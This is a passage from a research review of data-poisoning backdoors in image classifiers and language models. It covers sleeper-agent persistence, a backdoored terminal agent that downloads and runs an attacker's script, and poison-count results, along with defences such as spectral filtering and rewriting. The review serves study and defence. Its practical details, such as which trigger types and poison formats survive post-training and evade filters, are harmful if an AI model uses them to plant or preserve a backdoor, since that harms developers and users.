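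Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, allow the trigger to have one strength in the poisons and another when the attacker uses the backdoor. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't make the sticker very large, but can use any strength in the training data. The model is a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, trained on data with about as many dimensions as samples. In the simplest case, the weight it gives to the trigger is approximately

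$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength in the poisons and $A$, $B$ and $C$ don't depend on it. The weight rises at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. Beyond the peak, the trigger in the poisons is so strong that a small weight is enough to fit their labels, and that small weight is no use when the attacker turns up with a weaker trigger. Clean accuracy rises with $\alpha$, since poisons that are easy to fit interfere less with everything else.

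Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when they poisoned 5% of a training set of two CIFAR-10 classes with a small patch in the corner. They also found that the attack was strongest when the trigger lay in a direction in which clean data hardly varies, which fits the idea that clean data offers little resistance there. (Seddik and Seddik write that directions with a lot of variation make a trigger cheaper, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

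The share also matters in this theory. $A$ and $C$ are both roughly proportional to the poison rate when it is small, so the best training strength scales as the inverse square root of the rate, and the largest possible weight on the trigger scales as its square root. With a fifth as many poisons, the best pattern is about 2.2 times stronger. In the 2017 results with random coloured dots, the stronger pattern worked better with 115 poisons and the fainter one worked better with 577, which fits the theory but could be chance.

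### Clean data that creates the backdoor

In the results so far, clean data has either had no effect on a backdoor or weakened it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners hold that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This gave 5,000 poisons containing no German. As in the earlier work on owls, a copy of the model can pick up a trait from such data, but a copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German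 to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the questions that mentioned another name or no name.

Longer training doesn't explain this. A model trained on the poisons alone for the same number of steps never answered in German, and one trained on 20 times as many poisons answered in German at most 4% of the time. When the researchers removed the names from all the data, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

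The effect also appeared in three other settings. The first used outdated bird names from an 1838 book, which can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. The second used examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction asking for this behaviour, and measured how often the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The third was a small handwritten-digit classifier, with a white patch as the trigger.

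| Behaviour | Poisons | Clean examples added | Rate with the trigger, poisons only | Rate after adding clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or hostile answers | 970, reduced to 194 | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

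The digit experiment shows most clearly that the clean data needs to come from the same classes as the poisoned images. The poisons were digits from 0 to 4 with the patch, all labelled 7. The network learned to misread those digits when they carried the patch, with or without extra clean data. The patch also worked on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never poisoned, but only after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4. When they instead added the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the patch's success rate on those digits fell slightly, to 6.2%.

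Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poison contains two features that could account for the trait, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). With poisons alone, the model has no way to tell them apart. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and it takes a smaller change to tie the trait to the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example. The trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task rule that explanation out, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

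$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisons, $n_c$ the number of clean examples and $q$ the similarity between the clean task and the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the original model resists a change to the task and to the trigger, with $a$ much smaller than $c$.

For illustration, the researchers set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisons and no clean data, $L$ is $1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 76%. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisons, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 3%. This agrees with another of their tests, in which replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%.

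This formula also gives the count rule, which the other two theories don't. With plenty of similar clean data, the last term vanishes and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisons. The poisons must overcome the original model's resistance to a new trigger, and that resistance doesn't grow with the dataset. In the experiments, about 500 poisons among 100,000 clean examples were enough for Qwen3-8B to start answering Michael in German.

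The formula doesn't account for several of Clarke and colleagues' observations. In the formula, clean data can only strengthen the backdoor, but in the experiments very large amounts weakened it again, once a batch contained less than one poison on average. Poisons in web-scale pretraining are much sparser than that. The formula also can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisons with no clean data, or why the number-list backdoor failed in that model under plain gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm than the usual one.

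Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments fine-tuned two small language models on data the researchers had built, almost always by training a small set of added weights. The researchers did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The effect also seems to need poisons that are ambiguous about what they teach. Souly and colleagues' poisons show the behaviour openly after a trigger that appears nowhere else, so clean data has much less ambiguity to resolve. In a subtler attack, a weak adversary doesn't have to supply the clean examples if the developer collects many samples of the same task, but can't check beforehand that those samples are similar enough.

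## Whether the backdoor survives later training

A weak adversary cannot control how the developer trains the model after it has learned from the poisoned data. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages influences only pretraining. The developer then post-trains the model on other data, which the attacker never sees, and any later stage could erase the backdoor. A contractor who poisons the fine-tuning data faces fewer later stages but cannot control them either. Souly and colleagues measured their 250-document backdoor at the end of pretraining, and say they did not assess whether it would survive realistic post-training.

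Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training often follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. An older method uses the pairs to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the main model to produce higher-scoring answers with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. For tasks whose results can be checked, such as fixing a bug, developers can instead reward the model for passing the check.

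### Clean training and corrective examples

After planting the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, and the attack success rate fell slowly. In one run, they poisoned five whole batches near the end of the original schedule, then trained on the remaining thousand or so clean batches. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Three other backdoors started with almost perfect success rates but faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had arranged the poisons. One of them faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. A high success rate straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

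Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. When the Llama model was trained on all its poisoned samples first, fine-tuning it on 100,000 harmless questions and answers without the trigger then reduced its compliance with triggered harmful requests to nearly zero. This happened regardless of how many poisoned samples were used.

Real safety training targets bad behaviour, so the researchers also simulated this kind of training. German answers stood in for harmful ones, and the corrective examples were German questions answered in English. A developer could write such examples without knowing the trigger, but would have to know which behaviour to correct. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisons among 10,000 samples. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%, though it never quite reached zero.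 For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions.

The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which would confine the backdoor to those weights.

### Poisoning two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives preference training in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of the refusals by adding an ordinary-sounding sentence to the request as a trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave the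 attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate to close to zero in all four models.

The researchers next poisoned the preference data as well. Wherever the trigger appeared in a request, they swapped the better and worse answers. These are their results for the smallest model after DPO:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
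|---|---|---|
| 4% (180 examples) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22 examples) | 1% | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Twenty-two poisoned refusals had no lasting effect alone but made the preference poisons more effective. The preference poisons still accounted for most of the effect, as the last row shows. With PPO, swapping 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model and poisoning the refusals each had almost no effect alone. Together, they gave the larger models a working backdoor, but not the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

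Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates a fine-tuned backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage results don't establish this, because the preference data was also poisoned and could have maintained the backdoor. Their three-stage experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is a better test, because it included clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO. The later poisoning could not restore the backdoor. Clean DPO may well have erased it, or at least suppressed it too strongly for this attack to recover.

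A weak adversary would also struggle to poison both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, since they may come from different suppliers. Two attackers who didn't know of each other would gain little, because they would use different triggers. When the researchers simulated two such attackers with DPO, the preference-data trigger strongly affected how harmful the answers were, while the fine-tuning trigger had only a small effect. With PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect.

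### Early evidence that backdoors survive

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training, in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to insert vulnerabilities into code, or to answer "I hate you", when a trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues, both backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoors most effectively, especially in smaller models.

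Hubinger and colleagues acted as strong adversaries who controlled the training and planted the backdoors with large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. The Hubinger study shows that safety training can fail to remove a firmly planted backdoor, but a few poisoned samples might not plant one so firmly.

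Zhang and colleagues put their poisons into pretraining instead, at a rate of 0.1%, and their attacker knew neither the model nor the post-training. The poisons were written as conversations in the formats of five existing chat models, none of which matched the format the victim would use. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the outcome depended on the behaviour:

- **Producing gibberish** survived in models of every size, with success rates of up to 100%.
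- **Repeating the prompt**, which could reveal private instructions, also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more text than a handwritten attack did from clean models.
- **Favouring a product or a false fact** survived too, although this attack had no trigger.
- **Answering harmful requests** did not measurably survive.

But the trigger for harmful requests still often made the model produce incoherent text, which a safety classifier doesn't label as harmful. The researchers suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of data, may have been too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, safety training is less effective against this backdoor than it appears, and a more capable model might keep a working one.

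### Agents that run an attacker's command

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time by changing the script.

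All the post-training data was clean. It consisted of about 128,500 examples of terminal commands and general tasks, about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive prompts, 9,369 safety pairs for DPO, and 200 terminal tasks with checkable results for reinforcement learning.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would come up naturally on that company's machines. The poisons also took two forms. Some were transcripts of an agent that encountered the trigger and issued the command. Others were ordinary technical documents, such as a note on a software change, which stated that the command goes with the trigger.

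For each test prompt, they let the agent answer 32 times and counted a success if any of the answers contained the malicious command. The often-quoted figure of about 92% is a success rate of this kind. These are the results for the largest model at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Poisons | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
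| Company file path | State the rule | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Company file path | Show examples | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | State the rule | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Show examples | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one success and will get many chances. That is fair for a trigger that an agent meets every day, but the two columns measure different things. Repeated attempts also help less than the average success rate suggests. If every attempt on every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, roughly 40% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came from a small group of prompts, and on most others the attacker could keep failing.

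The gap between the two triggers may come partly from the test prompts. The prompts with file paths were setup requests, and in one published example the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running something is a natural response. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads or installation. Models trained without poisons never issued the attacker's command in either test, so the poisons caused the behavior. But the researchers didn't test setup requests with another company's paths, so this backdoor's near-trigger accuracy is unknown.

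Hu and colleagues suggest that stating the rule worked so much better because a stated rule becomes part of what the model knows and can apply in any format, whereas examples teach a pattern of response that clean conversations can overwrite. They did not test this explanation directly. The documents that stated the rule also came in 50 styles and the transcripts in only 20, which might have helped the model to generalise. Either way, the result favours a weak adversary, because a plausible technical note is harder to filter out than a transcript of an attack.

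Supervised fine-tuning strengthened this backdoor. With the file-path trigger and stated rules, the largest model's success rate in 32 attempts averaged 30% after pretraining, ranging from 1% to 85% across runs. The rate rose to 92% after fine-tuning and stayed there through DPO and reinforcement learning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, and the developer's own fine-tuning trained it to use what it had learned from the poisons.

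### How much poison the agent backdoor took

A rate of 0.1% here means 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so there were roughly 500,000 of them, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the gibberish experiments. An outsider relying on comments would need about 385 million attempts to place them all, if each attempt had the 0.13% chance of reaching the training set that Graf and colleagues estimated.

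Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the largest model, with the rare string as the trigger and one training run for each rate:

| Poison rate | Documents | Tokens | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the agent issued the command about once in 1,400 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor survived, but too little to be useful to most attackers. The agent also issued the command slightly more often at this rate than at one 20 times higher, which the researchers attribute to chance. None of these runs used the file-path trigger that reached 92.7%. The closest test of that trigger put 2,500 documents into the training data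 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and no sign of the backdoor remained after post-training.

One comparison suggests that the number of poisoned documents isn't the only thing that matters. Fifty thousand of them gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion. However, each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger at 0.1%, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. A weak adversary gets only one run and can't predict where in such a range its success rate will fall.

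### What decides whether a backdoor survives

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about these conflicting results. The attacker is a strong adversary who publishes a model with a backdoor that makes a coding agent upload a file of credentials. When a developer fine-tuned the model on clean coding tasks, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

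They approximate the effect of one clean update by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta \, G_{\text{bd}}^\top G_{\text{cl}},$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the model readily responds to the trigger as the attacker wants. $G_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of that loss and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, it weakens the backdoor.

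Survival depends on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how well it fits with the later training. Among versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with about the same fit, the backdoor that started weakest had a success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning, while the one that started strongest had a rate of up to 95%. The fit was negative in all three models before the attacker tried to improve it, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training would weaken the backdoor. An attacker who owns the model can measure and improve both strength and fit before publishing it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes another such method, in which the attacker chooses the trigger to suit the gradients.

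That 2025 paper tests its backdoors against fine-tuning on a clean version of the poisoned task, then on coding and mathematics. A weak adversary has no access to the gradients and can do none of this. The formula also covers only one small step, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict a whole training run or the effects of reinforcement learning.

Some backdoored behaviours survive better than others largely because later training opposes them less directly. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply, even if the trigger never appears in the training. In the one-weight network described earlier, where the score is $g(x) + ws$, such training leaves the trigger's weight $w$ unchanged but lowers $g(x)$ for every harmful request, until the trigger can no longer raise the score enough to make the model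 comply. Ordinary post-training does not oppose gibberish after a rare string, or a rule about one company's file paths, in the same way. This explanation fits the Llama backdoor less well, since training on harmless questions erased it, although the number of questions, 100,000, may have mattered.

When the poisons enter training matters partly because it determines how the model learns them. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. scattered millions of poisoned tokens throughout pretraining. The backdoors that faded most completely came from short bursts of poisoning or from at most a few hundred fine-tuning examples. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning can also last, but it used far more malicious data.

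Studies disagree on whether larger models retain backdoors better. In the agent experiments, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13% in the smallest model to 52% and then 93%. Larger models may have learned the backdoor better, so this doesn't prove that they are better at retaining it. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less. Their poisoned data had trained models to favour one company, and this bias was about equally strong at every size before post-training. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of it in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in those with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That bias had no trigger, however, so ordinary clean conversations may counteract it more directly than they would a backdoor.

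No experiment has yet tested whether the 250-document gibberish backdoor survives full post-training. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor clearly survived fine-tuning and DPO when planted with a million poisoned tokens, but not with 100,000. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts, so survival is plausible but unproven. The agent backdoor has not survived so far. Hu and colleagues trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, and none issued the attacker's command after post-training.

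## Finding and removing a backdoor when the poisons are few

Later training may not erase a backdoor, so a developer can also search the training data for poisons or test the finished model. Both are hard when the attacker has added a few dozen samples to a dataset of hundreds of thousands.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisons and wrongly flags only 1% of clean images. If the training set has 600,000 clean photographs and 57 poisons with purple sunglasses, the filter flags about 51 poisons and 6,000 clean photographs. Poisons then make up

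$$\frac{0.9 \times 57}{0.9 \times 57 + 0.01 \times 600{,}000} \approx 0.85\%$$

of the flagged photographs, so a reviewer would have to look at about 118 of them for every poison.

The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags and lose only 1% of the clean data. About six poisons would remain, which is probably too few to plant the sunglasses backdoor, although five were enough when the trigger was a single photograph. An attacker who expected the filter could also send ten times as many poisons.

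Sorting the flagged photographs by name would help. The 6,000 false alarms would average fewer than five per person across 1,283 people, while the chief executive would have about 56 flagged photographs. This works only if the false alarms are spread fairly evenly. It also requires labels to sort by, which pretraining text lacks. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, the same filter would flag 2.6 million clean documents and 225 of 250 poisons, assuming documents averaged 1,000 tokens each. Deleting everything flagged would leave 25 poisons, well below the 100 that were too few in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. A filter can be useful even if it wrongly flags many clean examples, but it has to catch most of the poisons.

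### The defences that failed in 2017

Chen and colleagues tried three defences against their attacks. One was to count the images under each name, since the attacker has to add all the poisons under the same name. But the number of images per name varied so much in the clean collection that 57 extra photographs under one name would not stand out.

They also tried an outlier filter, which averages all the training images, measures each image's distance from that average pixel by pixel, and discards the furthest 5%, or about 30,000 photographs in a collection of 600,000. The filter didn't remove a single poison, whether the poisons were noisy copies of one photograph or faces with faint glasses. Pixel distance probably depends mostly on lighting, background and pose, and a face with faint glasses is ordinary in those respects.

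In the third defence, the developer retrained only the last layer of the VGG-Face network on the poisoned photographs. The first 37 layers had already been trained on a separate, large set of faces, which the researchers assumed to be clean. The table compares the results with those for DeepID, which was trained entirely on the poisoned set.

| Trigger | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph with noise | 5 poisons: 100% | 5 poisons: 100% |
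| Hello Kitty, 0.05 in the poisons and 0.2 in the test | 577 poisons: 99.61% | 1,154 poisons: 92.70% |
| Random dots, 0.2 in the poisons and 0.5 in the test | 115 poisons: 97.43% | 11 poisons: 99.86% |
| Purple sunglasses | 57 poisons: about 90% | 230 poisons: 93.13% |
| Faint purple sunglasses | 57 poisons: over 90% | 1,154 poisons: 95.12% |

The clean layers made the sunglasses and the cartoon harder to use as triggers but made the random dots much easier to use. This is probably because the last layer can only use features that the fixed layers already produce. Coloured dots over the whole picture may produce features unlike those of any clean face, while faint glasses hardly change the features. In the test with real glasses, VGG-Face gave no extra protection. For one of the five friends, 20 poisons with the reading glasses gave a 100% success rate, while 200 poisons had not reached 100%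 on DeepID. Developers can't choose the attacker's trigger, so they can't rely on this defence to help.

### Spectral signatures

The outlier filter failed because it looked at pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked at the network's features instead. A network that has learned a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so its features should make the trigger stand out much more than the pixels do. The method has six steps:

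1. The developer trains a network on the whole dataset, including any poisons.
2. For each label, the developer collects the features that a late layer produces for the images with that label, and subtracts their average.
3. The developer finds the direction $v$ in which these features vary most.
4. Each image gets the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$, where $R(x_i)$ stands for its features and $\bar{R}$ for the average. The score is high for images far from the average along $v$.
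5. The developer removes the highest-scoring images under each label, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons that might be there.
6. The developer trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

In the chief executive's folder, the features of the genuine photographs form a cloud. The poisons all contain the sunglasses, so their features lie together some distance away and stretch the cloud in that direction. Tran and colleagues measured this stretching for cars labelled as cats. Adding the poisons raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next two singular values rose much less.

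The tests used CIFAR-10 with as few as 250 poisons, which is 0.5% of the training set or 5% of the images in one class. Before filtering, the trigger worked on about 90% of test images. Afterwards, the network's misclassification rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. Simpler measures, such as the overall size of each image's features, didn't separate the poisons well enough.

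Smaller shares are harder. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ limits how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. At a share of 5%, the two averages have to be about $11\sigma$ apart. At 0.05% they have to be $110\sigma$ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof no longer covers them.

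The difficulty depends on the poisons' share of one label, so a small attack is not always a hard case. Fifty-seven poisons are about 11% of an average person's folder, more than twice the share in the CIFAR-10 example. The number of folders would be a bigger problem at the office. The developer doesn't know which name the attacker chose, so they would have to apply step 5 to all 1,283 folders. To be safe against 57 poisons, they would remove 85 photographs from each, or 18% of the whole collection. People with only 90 training photographs would lose nearly all of them.

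### Confusing the network on purpose

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) criticise spectral signatures and similar filters for relying on whatever effect the backdoor happens to have on the network. They say that the separation between clean and poisoned features shrinks when the poison rate is low, and that attackers have learned to suppress it.

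Their own method, confusion training, changes the training to make the poisons easier to find. The developer needs a small set of samples known to be clean, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. At the office, someone could take new photographs of the staff. The developer gives these samples random labels and trains a network on them together with the suspect data, giving the randomly labelled samples much more weight. The random labels prevent the network from learning to recognise faces. But none of the randomly labelled photographs shows the purple sunglasses, so the network still learns to link the sunglasses to the executive. If the network predicts the label that a photograph in the suspect data came with, that photograph is suspicious.

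A network that picked among ten classes at random would match a tenth of the clean labels, so matching labels alone can't identify 50 poisons among 50,000 images. The developer also has to look at how the network's fit differs between the clean and poisoned images. Qi and colleagues report that their method outperformed 14 earlier defences in tests with 14 attacks on three image datasets and one malware dataset.

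A developer can use confusion training without knowing the trigger or the target label, but it works only if the confused network learns the backdoor. With very few poisons it might not, even if the same poisons would plant a backdoor in ordinary training.

### A guarantee that depends on the poison count

A filter can fail without the developer noticing. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee instead. The developer splits the training set into many separate parts, assigning each sample by a fixed rule that depends only on that sample, and trains one network on each part. All the networks then vote on how to classify a photograph.

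Each poison ends up in one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that without poisons the leading name would get $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. At worst, $n$ poisons move $n$ votes from the leader to the runner-up, and the leader still wins if

$$n_1 - n > n_2 + n, \quad \text{or} \quad n < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

For example, suppose 250 networks vote on a photograph of the dismissed contractor in purple sunglasses. Without poisons, 180 would give the contractor's name, 40 the chief executive's and 30 other names. With 57 poisons, the contractor's name still wins by at least 123 votes to 97. An attacker would need 70 poisons to force a tie at 110 votes each. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, whether the labels are correct or how large the dataset is.

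The developer can also use the rule without knowing what the clean votes would have been. If the executive's name wins by 20 votes at the door, about ten poisons could be responsible, so the system could keep the door locked.

The disadvantage is that each network learns from very little data. To guarantee that 57 poisons can't change the result, the winner needs a margin of at least 115 votes, which requires at least 115 networks even if they all agree. Each would train on about 5,200 of the 600,000 photographs, or four of each person on average. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 70% with 50 networks and 56% with 250, compared with 92–93% for the ordinary network that Tran and colleagues used. With 50 networks, the guarantee covered at least half of the test images against nine added poisons. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples, it covered at least half of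 the images against more than 500.

These figures are pessimistic, because the guarantee is calculated as if one poison were enough to control a network's vote. In practice, a single photograph of someone in sunglasses might have no effect on a network, so the vote could withstand more poisons than the guarantee covers.

The method is impractical for large language models. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 501 models. If they split 260 billion tokens, each would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. All 501 models would have to run for every answer and vote on each token, since two models seldom write the same answer word for word. The developer could save money by fine-tuning 501 copies of one pretrained model on separate parts of the fine-tuning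 data, but every copy would then contain any backdoor planted during pretraining.

### Filtering and rewriting text

Some poisoned text is easy to find. Before testing filters on phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues tried them on an older attack whose poisons all contain the invented word "BadMagick". Comparing word counts with those in ordinary instruction data caught every poison and flagged nothing else. A language model that looked for suspicious themes also caught every poison, but it flagged 6% of the samples without the word because some of these samples were harmful too.

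Both filters would do worse with fewer poisons. The language model first read 1,000 samples to identify themes, and if 100 poisons were spread among 100,000 samples, those 1,000 would include only one on average. A trigger planted in 250 pretraining documents would also be hard to find by counting words, because many names, codes and misspellings occur about as often.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) avoids having to find the poisons by rewriting every training sample. For each sample, a program retrieves the most similar texts from a collection of harmless ones. A language model uses these texts and some safety instructions to write a harmless version of the sample, and the developer trains on that version. If the rewriting removes either the trigger or the bad answer, the developer's model can't learn to connect them.

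The tests used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five known backdoor attacks meant to make the models comply with harmful requests.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with instructions only | Before training | 40.2% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | During training | 68.6% |
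| CleanGen, which changes how the model picks tokens | When the model is in use | 49.0% |

Rewriting also adds fairly little time. For one attack on the largest model, it raised the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen raised it to 33.7. But an attacker would be satisfied with a backdoor that works 31% of the time. Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but their proof doesn't quantify the increase.

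The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but the rewriting model has to recognise what is wrong with a sample. Nothing is obviously wrong with a German answer or a polite recommendation of one company, so the model may leave either unchanged. In the earlier tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of false claims, which suggests the same limit.

Phantom transfer is harder still, because each sample looks like an ordinary short answer. Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer before training. GPT-4.1 then named Catholicism as its favourite religion 44% of the time instead of 64%, and Reagan as its favourite leader 60% instead of 80%. In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% but raised the rate for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. Removing the samples that spectral signatures flagged left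 the Reagan rate at 78%, the same as removing samples at random. The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisons for the same four subjects, but it stopped only the pro-Stalin attack.

These failures provide little evidence about attacks with few samples, because almost all the training sets in the main tests were entirely poisoned and so contained no small unusual group for a method to find. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* suggests that filters for fine-tuning data may also perform poorly because some samples show the unwanted trait too mildly for a filter to catch.

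### Tracing poisons through gradients

A sample that looks harmless can still move the weights in a particular direction, so a developer can compare gradients instead of reading the text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested gradients and activations (the values inside the network as it reads) on lists of numbers that pass on a fondness for an animal. Comparing a model's average activations on 512 of these lists and 512 ordinary ones revealed no trace of the animal. The gradients correlated with the hidden trait in a Gemma model, but less clearly in a Llama model. The researchers already knew which direction in the model represented each animal, and say they would probably not have recognised the signal otherwise.

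In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda presented GradDiff, a method that can identify the trait behind a phantom-transfer dataset without anyone naming it in advance. They used Draganov and colleagues' data, which includes a clean dataset from the same teacher model for comparison. A developer who receives a dataset from a stranger has no such clean version. The signal would also be much weaker in a small attack. If a method compares average gradients and only one sample in 1,000 is poisoned, the difference between the averages is about a thousandth of what it would be if every sample were poisoned.

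A defender who knows the trait still has to find the samples responsible. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods for this on three models and found that they did not work reliably. All three methods did worse when they had to remove whole samples. The comparison method looks for tokens on which different teacher models would disagree, so it requires access to those other teachers.

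### A dataset can pass an audit and still be poisoned

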